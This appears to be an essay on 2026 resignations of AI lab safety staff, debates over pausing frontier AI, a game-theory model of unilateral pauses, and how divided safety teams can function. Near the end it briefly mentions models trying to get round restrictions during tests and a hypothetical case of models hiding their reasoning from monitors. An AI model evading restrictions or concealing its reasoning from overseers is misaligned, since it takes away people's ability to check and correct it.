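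### One researcher leaves and another stays

Some of OpenAI's senior safety people left in the summer of 2026. Axios names Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It gives no reasons for their departures, so they may not have been protests. But if the people who left were more worried than their successors, this sorting has the same effect on the company as if they had left in protest.

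Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September in protest. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and in a public post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before someone less responsible did.

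Coxon's argument was about the race between AI companies, not about misconduct. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it cut corners eventually. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that Coxon didn't call the safety work fake but thought it inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that he didn't think private companies should be making this decision alone.

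Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

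Coxon and Hubinger agreed about much of the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They probably disagree about what one person's presence changes. Hubinger has reason to stay if the lab would do the same work less safely without him, but reason to leave if people like him make a reckless race look responsible. Neither of them could settle that question by testing a model.

Coxon's exit prompted colleagues at Anthropic to speak, though Hirschman's original theory might suggest it would reduce the pressure inside the company. In 1993 Hirschman described something similar in East Germany, where the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 encouraged others to stay and protest. Rotblat's silent departure had no such effect, so how a person leaves seems to matter.

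Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, and senators from both American parties responded. This attention doesn't make his claims more likely to be true than Leike's. Lichtenberg points out that a warning can spread because people see others repeating it, whether or not it is correct. He also thinks the timing helped the post spread, since many Americans had already turned against data centres.

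### The argument reaches the chief executives

A few days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and he didn't credit Coxon. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

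This did not end the argument among staff. The sources who spoke to Mills in November described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

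Keeping models internal instead of releasing them doesn't answer the people who want training to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A lab could use such a model to build a more dangerous one, and outsiders would know less about it.

On 30 November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As a first step towards a speed limit, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. A slightly slower pace won't satisfy someone who thinks the work must stop. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had earlier compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario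 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

### Would staff desert a lab that paused?

The OpenAI board's defeat suggests a practical objection to stopping. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after those events, raises the same concern as Arnold, that staff would leave a paused lab for a rival. It focuses mainly on the people who make models more capable. They often have high status and have worked at the lab for a long time, so they could bring others with them. Their knowledge would speed up the rival, and a lab that expected this would be reluctant to pause.

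The post recommends giving staff early warning, keeping an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work, and offering paid leave to anyone unhappy. One reader suggested paying people mainly in money, because shares in future profits would lose much of their value during a pause. Another proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the lab stops. A sceptic replied that paying skilled people not to advance AI would help only until thousands of others had learned the same skills.

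The evidence is mixed. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were ready to leave to follow a popular chief executive, which isn't quite the same as leaving because of a pause. In August 2026 Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it did not pause than if it did. Coxon's job had been to make models more capable, so a lab shouldn't assume that everyone in that role wants to continue. But the training pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and nobody knows how many people would stay through an indefinite one. A lab could ask its staff now in an anonymous survey.

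### Stopping alone or stopping together

Many people at the labs think a halt could hold only if it covered the whole industry. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, a view quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any pause, arguing that China wouldn't join.

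The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one of two competing labs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This lab continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, this lab does better by continuing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

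The calculation changes if the rival might respond to a pause. Suppose the rival will certainly continue if this lab does, but will follow a pause with probability q. Pausing first is then worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 1, so pausing first is better when q is above one third. A rival that cares only about winning would never follow, because continuing alone is worth 4 to it and pausing together is worth 3. The case for pausing first therefore depends on the rival sharing the fear, or on a government that can make the rival stop.

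People who favour a lone pause mostly argue that q is higher than the labs admit. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* criticises Anthropic for ignoring how the rest of the world might react. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The July letter is some evidence for this side, since it shows senior people at rival labs share some of these fears. But q might still be well below one in three, and a lab that paused alone would then have given up its influence for nothing.

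This also explains how someone can want the whole industry to stop and still work hard at a lab. A manager who hears "we shouldn't be doing this" should ask whether the speaker means that nobody should do it or that this lab shouldn't, even if others will. Only the second view gives someone a clear reason to refuse the work.

### What a doubter can do

A researcher who doubts that the work should continue can stay and try to persuade colleagues. Staying gives them access to the models, a say in decisions and perhaps the right to halt a run, but it also exposes them to salaries, shares and friendships that make the work easier to accept. People who choose to stay could write down what would make them leave and give it to someone outside the company who will ask them about it.

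Staff who speak publicly without resigning, as Hubinger did, give legislators information they can't get elsewhere. If worried staff say nothing, outsiders may reasonably conclude that they are content. The drawbacks are that colleagues may become less frank with the speaker and that the public can't check the claim. The law may not protect the speaker much, since whistleblower rules are poorly suited to the opinion that a lawful project shouldn't exist.

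Researchers who leave stop contributing to work they think is wrong, and any money they give up makes their warning more credible. But they also lose their say in the team's later decisions. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on how replaceable they are and where they go, since a researcher who moves to another frontier lab is still taking part in the race.

A fourth option is to keep the dispute out of daily work. Its defenders can say that a team has to judge each run on the current evidence, and that nobody can concentrate if every meeting returns to the risk of catastrophe. The danger, as Oppenheimer's refusal to circulate Szilard's petition shows, is that the question never gets a hearing anywhere. The arrangement is fair only if the team makes time for the question elsewhere, such as at a quarterly meeting with a board member present.

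### Can a team work well while this divided?

No study has measured how well safety teams perform when their members disagree about whether the project should exist. The cases suggest that some such teams can at least function. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb while many of its Chicago scientists objected to the plan for using it, though most of Chicago's work was over by then. A more useful example is Hubinger, who co-wrote the internal review that accepted Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from Claude Opus 4. Someone who thinks the project may end in disaster can still believe that one model is safe, and so can assess it honestly.

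This works if colleagues can trust each other not to let their views of the project affect their estimates. A doubter may be tempted to exaggerate the danger of a run in order to stop it, and an enthusiast to play it down. The team can ask everyone to record a forecast before each test, such as how many times a model will try to get round a restriction, and compare the forecasts with the results. It can also ask a persistent objector which result would change their mind about this run. If none would, the objection belongs in the meeting about the project, as does the support of an enthusiast whom no result could persuade to stop.

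That meeting needs something definite to discuss. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but his promise doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company or who would judge it. A team could ask its leaders to answer these questions in writing. They might say, for example, that the project will end if two successive models hide their reasoning from monitors and nobody finds a remedy within six months. Team members could then check whether that had happened, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else.

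The arrangement also depends on some doubters staying. A lab can ask people who leave whether the project itself was a reason, and report their answers to its board. If it loses several known doubters in a year, it should replace them on its review panels with outsiders who have similar doubts before it approves another large run.
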